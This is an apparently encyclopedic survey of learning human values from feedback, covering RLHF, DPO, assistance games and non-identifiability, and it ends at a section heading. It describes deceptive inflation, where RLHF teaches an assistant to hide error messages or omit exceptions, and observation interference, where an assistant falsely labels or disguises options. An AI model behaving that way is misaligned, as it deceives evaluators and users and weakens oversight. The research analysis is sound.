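# Learning plural human values from feedback when an AI system sees only part of the world

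## Values, preferences and feedback

Value learning is the study of how an AI system could work out what people value from evidence about them, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer set in advance. It is part of AI alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The evidence is always indirect, because the system has to infer what people care about from their choices, ratings, complaints and the explanations they sometimes give. When people's values differ, a single account of those values may not fit everyone.

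Suppose an assistant summarises documents for a group of readers. Some want full detail, including the figures and exceptions, while others want only three lines. For each document, the assistant writes two summaries and a reader picks one. The assistant receives only the pick, without the reader's reasons and perhaps without their name. It has to learn from many such picks how to write the next summary.

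In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at the AI company OpenAI paid labellers to compare summaries of Reddit posts, and released 64,832 of these comparisons. Whether a longer summary is better depends on how much coverage one would trade for conciseness, and they admitted that any answer is partly arbitrary. To limit the problem, they kept only posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Their models still learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for this lowered the rate at which people preferred the models' summaries to the human-written ones by about 5 percentage points, to about 65% for the largest model.

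### What people value, what they prefer and what they click

A value is something a person cares about across many occasions and would offer as a reason, such as being well informed or not wasting an afternoon. A preference ranks two particular options on one occasion. Feedback is whatever the person then does that the system can record, such as a click. Alignment research often conflates the three. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticizes researchers for rarely addressing the difference between values and preferences explicitly, and argues that treating all feedback the same way equates a deep moral commitment with a surface preference.

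A person's preferences can change with her circumstances even when her values stay the same. For example, a reader who cares about understanding the reports she signs might choose a long summary on Monday but a short one on Friday, when she has a train to catch. An assistant that inferred from Friday's choice that she always wants short summaries would serve her badly the following Monday.

A labeller's feedback can differ from the labeller's own preferences. Labellers in the Reddit study judged how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who will read only the summary, so a labeller who finds detail tedious should still pick the fuller summary if it does that better. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call such answers "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, because they concern how good something is as a summary rather than whether the labeller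 wants it. Stiennon and colleagues also trained their labellers towards the researchers' own reading of the task. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. This agreement shows that the labellers had learned the researchers' standard, but it is weak evidence about what Reddit readers want.

Feedback can differ from a person's values even when it is sincere. Suppose a reader cares about accuracy but picks the summary that reads better, without noticing that it contains an invented fact. Her click correctly reports her preference at that moment, but it rewards an error she would reject if she knew about it. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite an experiment in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half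 of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. A system that learns from such clicks learns what people approve of, which may differ from what benefits them.

### From a reward to a choice

The formal work starts by replacing a person's values with a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or response a number. For a document x and a summary y, r(x, y) is the number that a reader's reward function gives the summary. A reader who wants detail and a reader who wants brevity have different reward functions. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation it can tell apart. For the assistant, the policy gives the probability of writing each possible summary of each document. The goal of training is to find a policy whose summaries earn high reward on average.

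Something has to connect the rewards, which nobody observes, to the picks. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model. Let d be the difference in reward between two summaries of the same document, d = r(x, y) − r(x, z). Then

P(the reader picks y over z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of d. If the two summaries have equal reward, d is 0 and each is equally likely to be picked. A difference of 1 gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Under this model, people therefore sometimes contradict themselves, more often when the options are close in reward. The scores have no natural zero, because the probabilities depend only on differences and adding ten points to every summary of a document does not change them.

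Bradley-Terry is the two-option case of a more general assumption, Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its expected utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways. For example, the framing of a question changes people's answers, and they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Bradley-Terry's logistic curve accounts only for random errors, so a system that relies on it will treat a systematic bias as part of what the person wants.

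An assistant can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about what a person wants from the options she picks. The rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the assistant thinks a reader is equally likely to want detail or brevity, and that a detail reader values the long summary 1 point above the short one while a brevity reader does the reverse. A detail reader would pick the long summary with probability 0.73 and a brevity reader with probability 0.27, so if she picks it, the assistant's belief that she wants detail rises from 0.5 to 0.73. If she picks the long summary again for another document, it rises to 0.88. The second update is valid only if the assistant knows that the same person made both picks.

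### Training on comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way of putting comparisons to use in training language models. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe three phases. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples of the task. They then have the model produce pairs of answers, collect people's picks, and fit a reward model, a network that outputs a single score for each answer, by choosing the scores that make the recorded picks most probable under Bradley-Terry. In the last phase they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The quantity they maximise is the average of

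r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the fine-tuned model it started from, and β sets the price of drifting away from it. Without that penalty the policy can wander off to strange texts on which the reward model's scores mean little.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known fact about the objective above: for any reward function, there is an exact formula for the best policy. Turned round, the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy,

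r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x.

The extra term would take a lot of computation to work out, but it cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same document. The resulting formula for the probability of each pick contains only the policy and its starting point, so developers can train the policy directly on the picks, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat RLHF on summarising and single-turn dialogue.

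In their standard form, both methods assume that the reward for a summary does not depend on who reads it. The function r takes only a document and a summary as inputs. When the picks come from many people, each method fits one reward function to all of them and treats disagreement between readers as noise.

### How the field came to rely on comparisons

The idea that a machine should be uncertain about what to value predates these methods. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed an agent that starts with a pool of possible utility functions (rules that score outcomes, much as reward functions do) and a probability for each. According to the summary on LessWrong, an online forum, he argued against plain reinforcement learning because maximising a specific reward can diverge from maximising value. His agent would update its probabilities as it interacted with its environment and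 judge each action by its expected value across the whole pool. In the summarising case, an assistant that is 0.88 sure its reader wants detail would calculate an expected advantage of 0.88 × 1 − 0.12 × 1, or 0.76 points, for the long summary. It would write that summary but keep a 0.12 probability that the reader wants brevity. The proposal does not specify which observations should count as evidence for which utility function, and much of the later work addresses this gap.

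In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares considers how an AI could learn values from labelled training data. Writers on alignment also came to distinguish narrow value learning, which learns what matters for a given task, from ambitious value learning. *Value Learning*, a sequence of essays on the Alignment Forum, describes the ambitious aim as giving an AI the correct utility function, and treats this as hard enough to justify asking again why anyone wanted one.

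A more practical line of work began in 2011, the same year as Dewey's paper. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, who that year independently introduced reinforcement learning from qualitative feedback such as pairwise preferences. The main alternative was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. Demonstrations have to be good to be useful, and people often do not act the way they would want a machine to act. Christiano and colleagues popularised the modern version of learning from comparisons in 2017, and the Reddit study followed in 2020. By 2023, RLHF had become the main way to fine-tune language models before release.

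The usual reward model leaves out part of Dewey's proposal, because it is a single best fit, with no pool of rival hypotheses and no record of how well another one explained the same choices. The problem that worried Dewey about fixed rewards also came back. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies more and more strongly against an early reward model, labellers judged that the summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

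### Are preferences a good stand-in for values?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the most developed case against four views that they call preferentist: that people act roughly to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rationality consists in maximising expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate. Few researchers defend all four together, but most alignment methods assume at least two.

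Zhi-Xuan and colleagues centrally argue that a preference ranks one option above another but contains no reason for the ranking. People build preferences, on the spot or out of habit, from richer concepts such as honesty, health or helpfulness, each of which takes some work to apply. The paper sketches this process in three stages: a person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs the results against each other as far as possible, and then makes a decision, which is the only part that a record of choices captures.

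The loss shows up when the options are new. Suppose a reader has picked the short summary for ten news stories in a row, and now asks for a summary of an employment contract. If she likes brevity for its own sake, the assistant should keep the summary short. If she picked short summaries because she already knew the news, she may want every clause covered. The ten picks fit both explanations equally well, and more picks about news will not help much in telling them apart.

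They add that preferences change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that interaction with an AI system partly creates the preferences it is supposed to reveal. Readers who get short summaries for a year may come to want them. If the only test is whether preferences are satisfied, a system could pass either by respecting its readers or by training them to accept what it produces.

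Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. This finding calls for some caution because they gathered the papers by following citations from four well-known works, including Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper and two others that train language models by RLHF, so the sample was already somewhat tilted towards preferences. They also describe a shift from human annotators to synthetic data and to language models acting as judges, where a recorded "preference" may not belong to any person.

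Practitioners can reply that choices between outputs are the feedback they are able to collect. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that comparing two outputs is much easier than demonstrating a good one and requires no skill at the task. Even so, the Reddit comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and asking for reasons would have taken longer. Training on the comparisons also worked. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. A critic who wants systems to learn thick concepts needs to explain where tens of thousands of examples will come from.

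The two sides are closer than this suggests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still use the picks, and they accept a single numerical reward for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one consideration against another. One of their examples, correctness against verbosity in maths homework, is nearly the same as the summarising case. They also think that RLHF as practised is already more sensible than its name suggests, because labellers apply standards such as helpfulness and the system learns to approximate them. For a general assistant, they would make the target an explicit ideal of good assistance that the people affected have agreed on. The assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences to meet that ideal.

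The remaining disagreement is over whether a person's choice is the target or evidence about the target. It seems to be evidence. The choice of a short summary on Friday is evidence about the reader, but how the assistant should interpret it depends on the train. A system that treats choices as evidence needs a model of how values and circumstances together produce them, and Bradley-Terry with one reward function is a very simple one. It may be good enough for one reader with one purpose, and Stiennon and colleagues claimed no more for it than that. They wrote that deciding what makes a good summary was fairly straightforward, but that tasks on which people disagree about the right behaviour would need significant care, with members of the affected groups helping to define what counts as good.

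## What the AI system cannot see

When a reader picks the short summary, the assistant's data records which of two texts she chose and very little else. It does not include her values. It may not include the state of the world, such as whether the summarised report is out of date. It also may not show who is answering or in what circumstances. The choice could come from the manager who signs the report or from a colleague covering for her, and either could be answering at leisure or two minutes before a meeting. Hidden context is anything that affects an answer and is missing from the learner's data.

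An AI system with partial observation sees signals that depend on the state of the world but do not fully reveal it. It can hold a belief, which assigns probabilities to the possible states and to the possible values of the people it serves, and revise that belief as signals arrive. The assistant might learn from a web search that the report is out of date, and from a calendar how busy the reader is. It has no comparable source for her values, so it has to infer them from what she does. How well it can do so depends on how much it knows about everything else that influenced her.

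The person giving feedback also misses things, like the reader who picked a summary without noticing that it contained an invented fact. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators in this position and contrasts this with earlier research on learning algorithms that lack information, such as who the raters are. The two problems need different remedies. An assistant that does not know a reader was in a hurry misinterprets an answer that was right for her. But if she missed an invented fact, her answer is itself mistaken, and knowing her full schedule would not help the assistant correct it.

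### One pick from a reader who may be in a hurry

Suppose half the readers value detail and half value brevity, and both types are in a hurry half the time. A reader who values detail picks the short summary with probability 0.8 when hurried and 0.2 otherwise. A reader who values brevity picks it with probability 0.9 either way. The assistant has all these numbers, and a new reader picks the short summary.

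If the assistant cannot see whether she was in a hurry, it has to average over both possibilities. A detail reader picks the short summary with overall probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, against 0.9 for a brevity reader. By Bayes' rule, the belief that she values detail becomes

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25 / 0.70, or about 0.36.

If the assistant can see that she is in a hurry, it uses 0.8 in place of the average, and the belief becomes 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or about 0.47. The belief drops only slightly from its starting value of 0.5 because hurried readers of both types mostly pick the short summary. If the assistant can see that she is not in a hurry, the belief falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 0.18. The last column below shows the results of the same calculation for a long pick.

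| What the assistant knows | Belief in "values detail" after a short pick | After a long pick |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the hurry | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| She is in a hurry | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| She is not in a hurry | 0.18 | 0.89 |

The figure of 0.36 is correct. Among many readers who pick the short summary once, about 36% will be detail readers. But the assistant treats them all alike, although knowing the time would have let it separate the readers it had learned almost nothing about from those who very probably want brevity.

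The figure also depends on how often readers are hurried. After a short pick, the belief would be 0.45 if readers were hurried nine times out of ten, and 0.22 if they were hurried one time in ten. If an assistant assumes readers are hurried nine times out of ten when they are hurried only half the time, it will overestimate the probability that a reader values detail after a short pick (0.45 instead of 0.36) and underestimate it after a long one (0.72 instead of 0.83).

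If the same reader makes a second short pick on another day, with a fresh chance of being in a hurry, the belief that she values detail falls to 0.24. If she makes both picks in one sitting, and so was hurried for both or neither, it falls only to 0.30.

Collecting picks from more readers does not necessarily help. Here 70% of all picks are short. That share would be the same if 29% of readers valued detail and nobody was in a hurry, or if 91% valued detail and were in a hurry four times out of five. An assistant that gets one anonymous pick per reader, and does not already know how common hurry is, cannot tell these populations apart however many picks it collects.

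### Assistance games

The calculation took the readers' habits as fixed, but a reader who knows that the assistant is learning from her might change hers. If she values detail and expects to use the assistant for a year, it could be worth picking the long summary even on a busy day, so that the assistant learns what she wants.

An assistance game is a model in which a human and an AI system share a reward function that only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the system only watches the human act. In an assistance game, it also acts and receives the same reward as the human, so it benefits from learning what she wants. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the 2016 paper proved that the human can get less reward than possible if she acts in the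 way that would be best if she were alone. The best joint strategy may be for her to actively teach while the system actively learns.

When readers pick summaries to teach the assistant what they value, the same pick can change its belief by a different amount. Suppose every detail reader decided to pick the short summary with probability only 0.2, hurried or not. A short pick would then lower the assistant's belief in "values detail" to 0.18, even if it could not see whether the reader was hurried. An assistant that did not know about the teaching would lower it only to 0.36. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that the change in the system's belief depends on the human's whole policy as well as on the observed action. The policy determines how likely that action was under each possible reward function.

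In the 2016 game the human knows everything relevant. This makes the game easier to solve, because it reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single decision-maker who cannot see the full state and acts on a belief about it. But the single planner must choose a rule that specifies the human's action for each reward function she might have, and with two summaries and ten possible reward functions there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) used the human's full information to remove this exponential factor, which made larger games solvable. In those games the human did teach the robot, and the robot earned her more reward by interpreting her actions as teaching.

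### When neither side sees everything

A reader who has not opened the document lacks full information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies the game without assuming full information. Earlier work had defined the game to allow for partial observation but had not examined what follows from it.

Their game has a set of world states and a set of actions for each player. At each step both players act, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and on both actions, and each player receives a signal about the result. The signals can differ. The reward is R(s, a, b; θ), where s is the state, a is the human's action, b is the assistant's action and θ stands for the human's values. She observes θ and the assistant does not. Both players know the probabilities with which the game begins.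 Each chooses a policy that maps everything she or it has seen and done so far to a next action, and the best pair of policies maximises the expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Both the assistant and the reader now have private information. The assistant has processed all eighty pages of the report, which the reader has not read in full, but it doesn't know her values or, perhaps, her deadline. Each has to act on guesses about what the other has seen and how the other will interpret it.

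Exact solutions are impractical to compute in general because a policy has to specify an action for every possible history of signals. After ten signals with two possible values each, there are 1,024 histories, and so 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign one of two actions to each, for one player at one step. Better methods avoid listing them all, but Emmons and colleagues note that their game is equivalent to a decentralised POMDP with two players, so finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer could check in exponential time, and no algorithm can solve every such game in time that grows only polynomially with its size. If the players shared all their private information, the game would become an ordinary POMDP, which is probably easier to solve but still hard.

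Restricted versions of the game are easier to solve. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a version played in repeated rounds. In each round, the human privately observes her current objective and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The guarantee compares their total reward over all rounds with a fixed fraction of what the best pair of simple policies would have earned in hindsight. This result is useful for an assistant that answers one request after another, but it does not solve the general game, where each side's information builds up over time.

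### Hiding something in order to learn

Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant that shares the reader's goals sometimes does better by showing her less than it could. They define observation interference as choosing an action that gives the human a less informative signal when another action would have had the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward. One signal is less informative than another if someone could produce it from the other by deleting or scrambling parts, without knowing the true state.

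Some interference is harmless. In one example, a user asks which versions of a program are available, and the assistant knows which ones are incompatible with her other software but has no way to tell her. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. Anyone who knows that policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. A good summary works similarly, since a reader who trusts the assistant's selection can infer that what it left out did not matter to her.

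Another example is directly about learning values. A user has to choose between two computers on a shared cluster. She cares strongly whether a machine is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only weakly about the brand of ordinary processor. The assistant knows neither preference. Her choice now is worth up to 1 point, and the assistant will later choose a machine for her with 10 points at stake. When both machines on offer are ordinary, her pick may show only which brand she likes. The assistant can learn the preference that matters later by making one of them look like a graphics machine before she picks. Assuming she is equally likely to prefer either kind, the assistant would otherwise guess right half the time, so the disguise gains 5 points on average and loses her at most 1.

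In the summarising case, suppose the assistant offers a reader two short summaries that differ only in tone. It can't learn from her choice whether she wants detail. It could learn something about this by labelling one of them "full version", but the label would be false.

The incentive arises because the human is short-sighted. Emmons and colleagues call her naive if she takes the option with the best immediate reward whenever her choice cannot affect the state of the world. A less short-sighted user could signal her preference through an agreed code, such as picking the first machine to mean "graphics" and the second to mean "ordinary". The assistant would then not need the disguise. But people do not choose computers or summaries this way. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games every best pair of policies includes either a human who is not naive or an assistant that interferes.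 This holds even if the assistant can send her any message, because she has the information that the assistant lacks.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". They show that a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs about the world, though less certain ones. That defence depends on her knowing the policy. An ordinary reader who sees a summary labelled "full version" will believe the label, so the distinction between interference and deception is hard to maintain in her case.

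### Letting the reader say what she wants

The assistant could instead ask the human what she wants. Emmons and colleagues state that when the two can send each other messages, every game has a best pair of policies in which the human is naive, meaning she takes what she sees at face value, and the assistant does not interfere with what she sees. Once she can say "I want detail", she no longer has to convey this through her picks and can pick whatever suits her at the moment. Messages from the assistant to the human remove the other motive for interfering, as in the software list example, where the assistant needed to pass on something it knew.

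The paper gives no separate proof of this theorem, but its definition of a channel shows what the result assumes. The sender must have enough different messages to convey all her private information, every message must arrive exactly as sent, and sending one must take no time and change nothing else in the game. The two sides must also understand the messages in the same way, because the theorem establishes only that a good pair of policies exists, not how a particular reader and assistant would arrive at it. Since the human observes θ, she must also know her own values well enough to state them.

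Real channels fall short on all of these points. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a related theorem, that communicating takes the human time and effort and that the two sides will sometimes misunderstand each other. They also note that asking is reasonable before a single decision but becomes tiresome when there are many. The theorem does support asking about a lasting preference once and remembering the answer, since the effort of asking is then spread over all the later summaries.

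An AI system can still have a motive to withhold information when there is a channel for communicating preferences. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7 points. A full manual page tells her which is better and by how much. A short summary tells her only which is better, so she values it at the average, 4. If she chooses by the logistic formula from the Bradley-Terry model, she earns an average of 3.86 points with the manual page and 3.93 with the summary, because she chooses the worthless setting more often when she knows the difference is only 1. Neither side has any private information here, so a channel would have nothing to convey.

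This last result is fragile. The gain is 0.07 points, and the paper proves that fuller information is at least as good for people who choose almost at random. The result also assumes that people make mistakes exactly as the logistic formula describes. Emmons and colleagues recommend testing other models of human choice and running studies with people. Their own experiment is a shopping game with a simulated customer. Hiding products lowered the reward when the assistant had no private information, but the more private information it had, the more reason it had to hide them. They also study one human at a time, so none of these results covers an assistant that serves readers with different values.

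### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The reader's limited view affects what she chooses and also what a system learns when it treats her choices as verdicts. Lang and colleagues analyse the second effect in RLHF for a single evaluator with fixed values.

Let s be everything that actually happened, G(s) its true value to her, and o the part she sees. On seeing o she forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened, and she values what she sees at its expected worth,

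V(o) = the sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s).

Her picks follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in reward replaced by the difference in V. The standard training method assumes that she saw everything, so it assigns the value V(o) to s itself. Lang and colleagues show that when each s always produces the same o, RLHF with unlimited data learns how good things look to the evaluator and trains the policy to maximise that. The same applies to DPO, which fits the policy to the same picks.

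Suppose a contract contains a costly exception that is easy to miss. A summary that reports the exception is worth 6 to the reader. A summary that lists no exceptions would be worth 8 if the contract had none, and 0 if the assistant had left one out. The reader thinks there is a 10% chance that such a summary omits something, so she values it at 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2. She prefers it to the one that reports the exception, and training on her choices rewards the assistant for leaving the exception out. She would prefer the summary that reports the exception only if she put the chance of an omission above 25%.

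In what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, the trained policy makes the evaluator overestimate its results by more, on average, than the truly best policy would, and so looks better to her. In their example, an assistant installing software can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. If the user is not suspicious enough of a log without errors, RLHF teaches the assistant to hide failures.

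The opposite fault is overjustification, where the policy reduces the evaluator's underestimation of its work but makes the work itself worse. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to discuss what comes next. A summarising assistant with a suspicious reader might pad three lines of content with page references and quotations to show that it had missed nothing. The reader would trust the result more than a short accurate summary, but like it less.

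At least one of these faults must appear whenever training produces a policy that looks best without being best, and the truly best policy does not look best. The proof compares the two policies. Moving from the truly best policy to the trained one raises the apparent value and lowers the real value, so the apparent value minus the real value increases. That difference equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation, so either overestimation has gone up, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimation has gone down, which is overjustification, or both.

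Telling the learner what the evaluator believes may not be enough to recover her values. In the contract example, a system that knew about her 10% suspicion could correctly read the value 7.2 as a mixture of two possibilities. Her picks fit values of 8 for a truly clean contract and 0 for an omission, but they also fit 7 and 9, since 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 and 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 9 both equal 7.2. Under the second pair, omitting an exception is the best thing the assistant can do. Unless other comparisons settle the matter, the system could not tell which pair is right, even with unlimited picks and a perfect model of her belief.

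Lang and colleagues characterise this ambiguity exactly. Her picks determine the true values up to two kinds of change. One is adding a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. The other is any change that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under her belief, whatever she sees. Sometimes no change of the second kind exists, and her picks then determine everything that affects behaviour. In that case, small errors in the model of her belief cause only small errors in the inferred values.

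Their experiments are small, with a simulated evaluator and two software-installation tasks. Ordinary RLHF learned a suboptimal policy in all four settings they report. Training that accounted for the evaluator's belief found the optimal policy in three of them. In the fourth, it still learned to hide errors, which they attribute to the remaining ambiguity. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted ambiguity there too.

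### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events on a computer, or to every possible version of a contract. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose a more manageable description, in which people think in terms of features such as accuracy or simplicity. One of their motivating cases is an early experiment in which evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes approved because the hand seemed to be grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If the system had information that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, it could attribute their approval to grasping.

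In this model, each feature of an output contributes its strength times how much the person likes it, and the output's true value is the sum of these contributions. Her feedback is the same sum, but with the strengths she believes are present. The system infers from her feedback how much she likes each feature, then applies those weights to the actual strengths.

This can work even when the person giving feedback makes mistakes. Suppose a reviewer scores two pieces of code that each have a security hole. She notices the hole in the first but misses the one in the second, and otherwise thinks the two are equally good. If the system knows what she noticed, it can work out from the difference between her scores how much she dislikes security holes, and mark the second piece down accordingly. If she had never noticed a security hole in anything, her scores would contain no information about how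 much she dislikes them, and a reward function that favoured security holes would fit her feedback perfectly.

The system needs the list of features the person cares about, and it must be able to detect how strongly each is present in an output, including features she cannot detect herself. It must also know what she believed about each example when she judged it. Unless it has prior knowledge that narrows down what she could value, the examples must be varied enough that the true features of anything it might produce are a weighted combination of her beliefs about the examples' features. For a summarising assistant, this means at the least that readers must sometimes notice an invented fact for their feedback to count against inventing facts. Lang and Forré's main analysis also assumes that the person can give each example an exact score. If she picks between examples instead, the scores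 are known at best up to a constant, and the guarantee then needs a further condition that Lang and Forré do not expect large AI models to meet.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody could write such a model down exactly, but they prove that a looser one can be enough. The looser model must be able to reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the correct model allows, and must itself leave no ambiguity. They suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model as the features, and approximating the evaluator's beliefs by prompting that AI model to think like a typical evaluator or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and report no experiments. As they say, it is unclear whether a model prompted to answer like a person also represents the world internally as that person does.

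Assuming a "typical evaluator" also causes a problem when an assistant has many readers. A lawyer and a trainee form different beliefs about the same summary, and so does one reader who skims it before a meeting and studies it the next day. Hurry, which made it hard to interpret a reader's choice of a short summary, also affects what she notices before choosing. To correct for her beliefs, the assistant again needs to know who is answering and in what circumstances. It cannot simply learn her beliefs and values together from her choices, because many combinations of beliefs and values would lead to the same choices. A version of this difficulty remains even when both the assistant and the reader can see everything.

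## Why choices alone do not reveal one person's values

Suppose an assistant knows everything about one reader's situation, including who she is, what she knows, how busy she is, and which summary she would pick in any circumstances. She has also read the documents, so no summary can mislead her. She always picks the short one. To conclude that she likes brevity, the assistant must assume that she is good at picking what she likes. A reader who likes detail, but always reaches for the quicker option and regrets it later, would make exactly the same picks.

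### Values and the way a person acts on them

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this worry into a formal argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, habits and biases, and her policy is π = p(R). The assistant can observe π, but it needs R to help her, so it has to separate her values from her way of acting on them.

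Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the assistant already knows the reader's policy and environment perfectly, so it can predict everything she will do and would learn nothing by watching her for longer. Even then, several different explanations fit her behavior.

| Her values | Her planner | Her pick |
|---|---|---|
| Short is 1 point better | Takes the better option | Short |
| Long is 1 point better | Takes the worse option | Short |
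| Both are equally good | Takes the short one, whatever her values | Short |
| Long is 1 point better | Takes the short one, whatever her values | Short |

The paper's first theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that leads from the reward function to the policy. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the person's values, since it produces the same policy whatever the reward function is.

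The problem remains if she sometimes picks the long summary. The Bradley-Terry formula can include a number β for how reliably she follows her values. The probability that she picks the short summary is then 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)), where d is how much better the short summary is for her. If she picks it 73% of the time, then β = 1 and d = 1 fit, but so do β = 2 and d = 0.5, or β = −1 and d = −1. Her picks determine only the product βd. The usual method sets β to 1, which is an assumption about her planner.

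Two interpretations of a person's behavior can predict the same choices but call for different help. A commenter on *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, an essay in the Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, doubted that a businessman who pursues profit differs in any relevant way from one who pursues losses but always does the opposite of what he wants. The difference doesn't matter for predicting him, but it matters to an assistant meant to help, which replaces the person's planner with its own and keeps only the reward function. Such an assistant would give the reader short summaries under one interpretation and long ones under the other.

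The assistant cannot guarantee a small loss either. Suppose the right kind of summary is worth 1 point to her and the wrong kind −1. If it always writes short summaries, it may lose 2 points each time. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 point on average whatever she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, whatever a system does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

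### Why preferring the simplest explanation does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, does not identify the right values. They measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any pair of planner and reward function that fits the reader can be run to produce her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a programmer could turn a program for her policy into a complete explanation by adding a few lines. One way is to add a planner that always outputs this policy and a reward function that is zero everywhere, which implies that she acts out of habit and wants nothing. Another is to add a reward function that gives 1 point for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes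 the highest immediate reward. This implies that she has never made a mistake, because she wanted only to do exactly what she did. Both explanations are absurd, although they are about as simple as any explanation of her policy can be.

Reversing the signs causes a separate problem. For any planner p, there is an opposite planner that treats every reward function as if it were its negative. If p and R explain her behaviour, the opposite planner with −R explains it just as well because the two reversals cancel. The second explanation takes only a few more symbols to write down, so even if someone found her true values, an explanation using their exact opposite would be about as simple.

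These results depend on the programming language, because the right explanation could have the shortest program in a contrived language. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write. They also argue that measuring a program's running time as well as its length would not remove the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that simplicity favours the absurd explanations also requires the sensible explanation to be more complex, which they offer as a conjecture. A sensible explanation has to specify how biased a person is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a full explanation would have to include such details, and that the policy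 alone does not settle which of them count as biases. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one.

This step is the weakest because an explanation can be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce very complex behaviour. If people really do act by applying something like a planner to something like values, the sensible explanation could be the shortest, and the absurd ones would be slightly longer because they start from the finished policy. A similar argument would count against physics, where a list of events in order fits every observation, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding physical laws. The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss because it differs from the sensible one by a few symbols at most, and which is shorter may depend on the programming language.

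### What the replies assume

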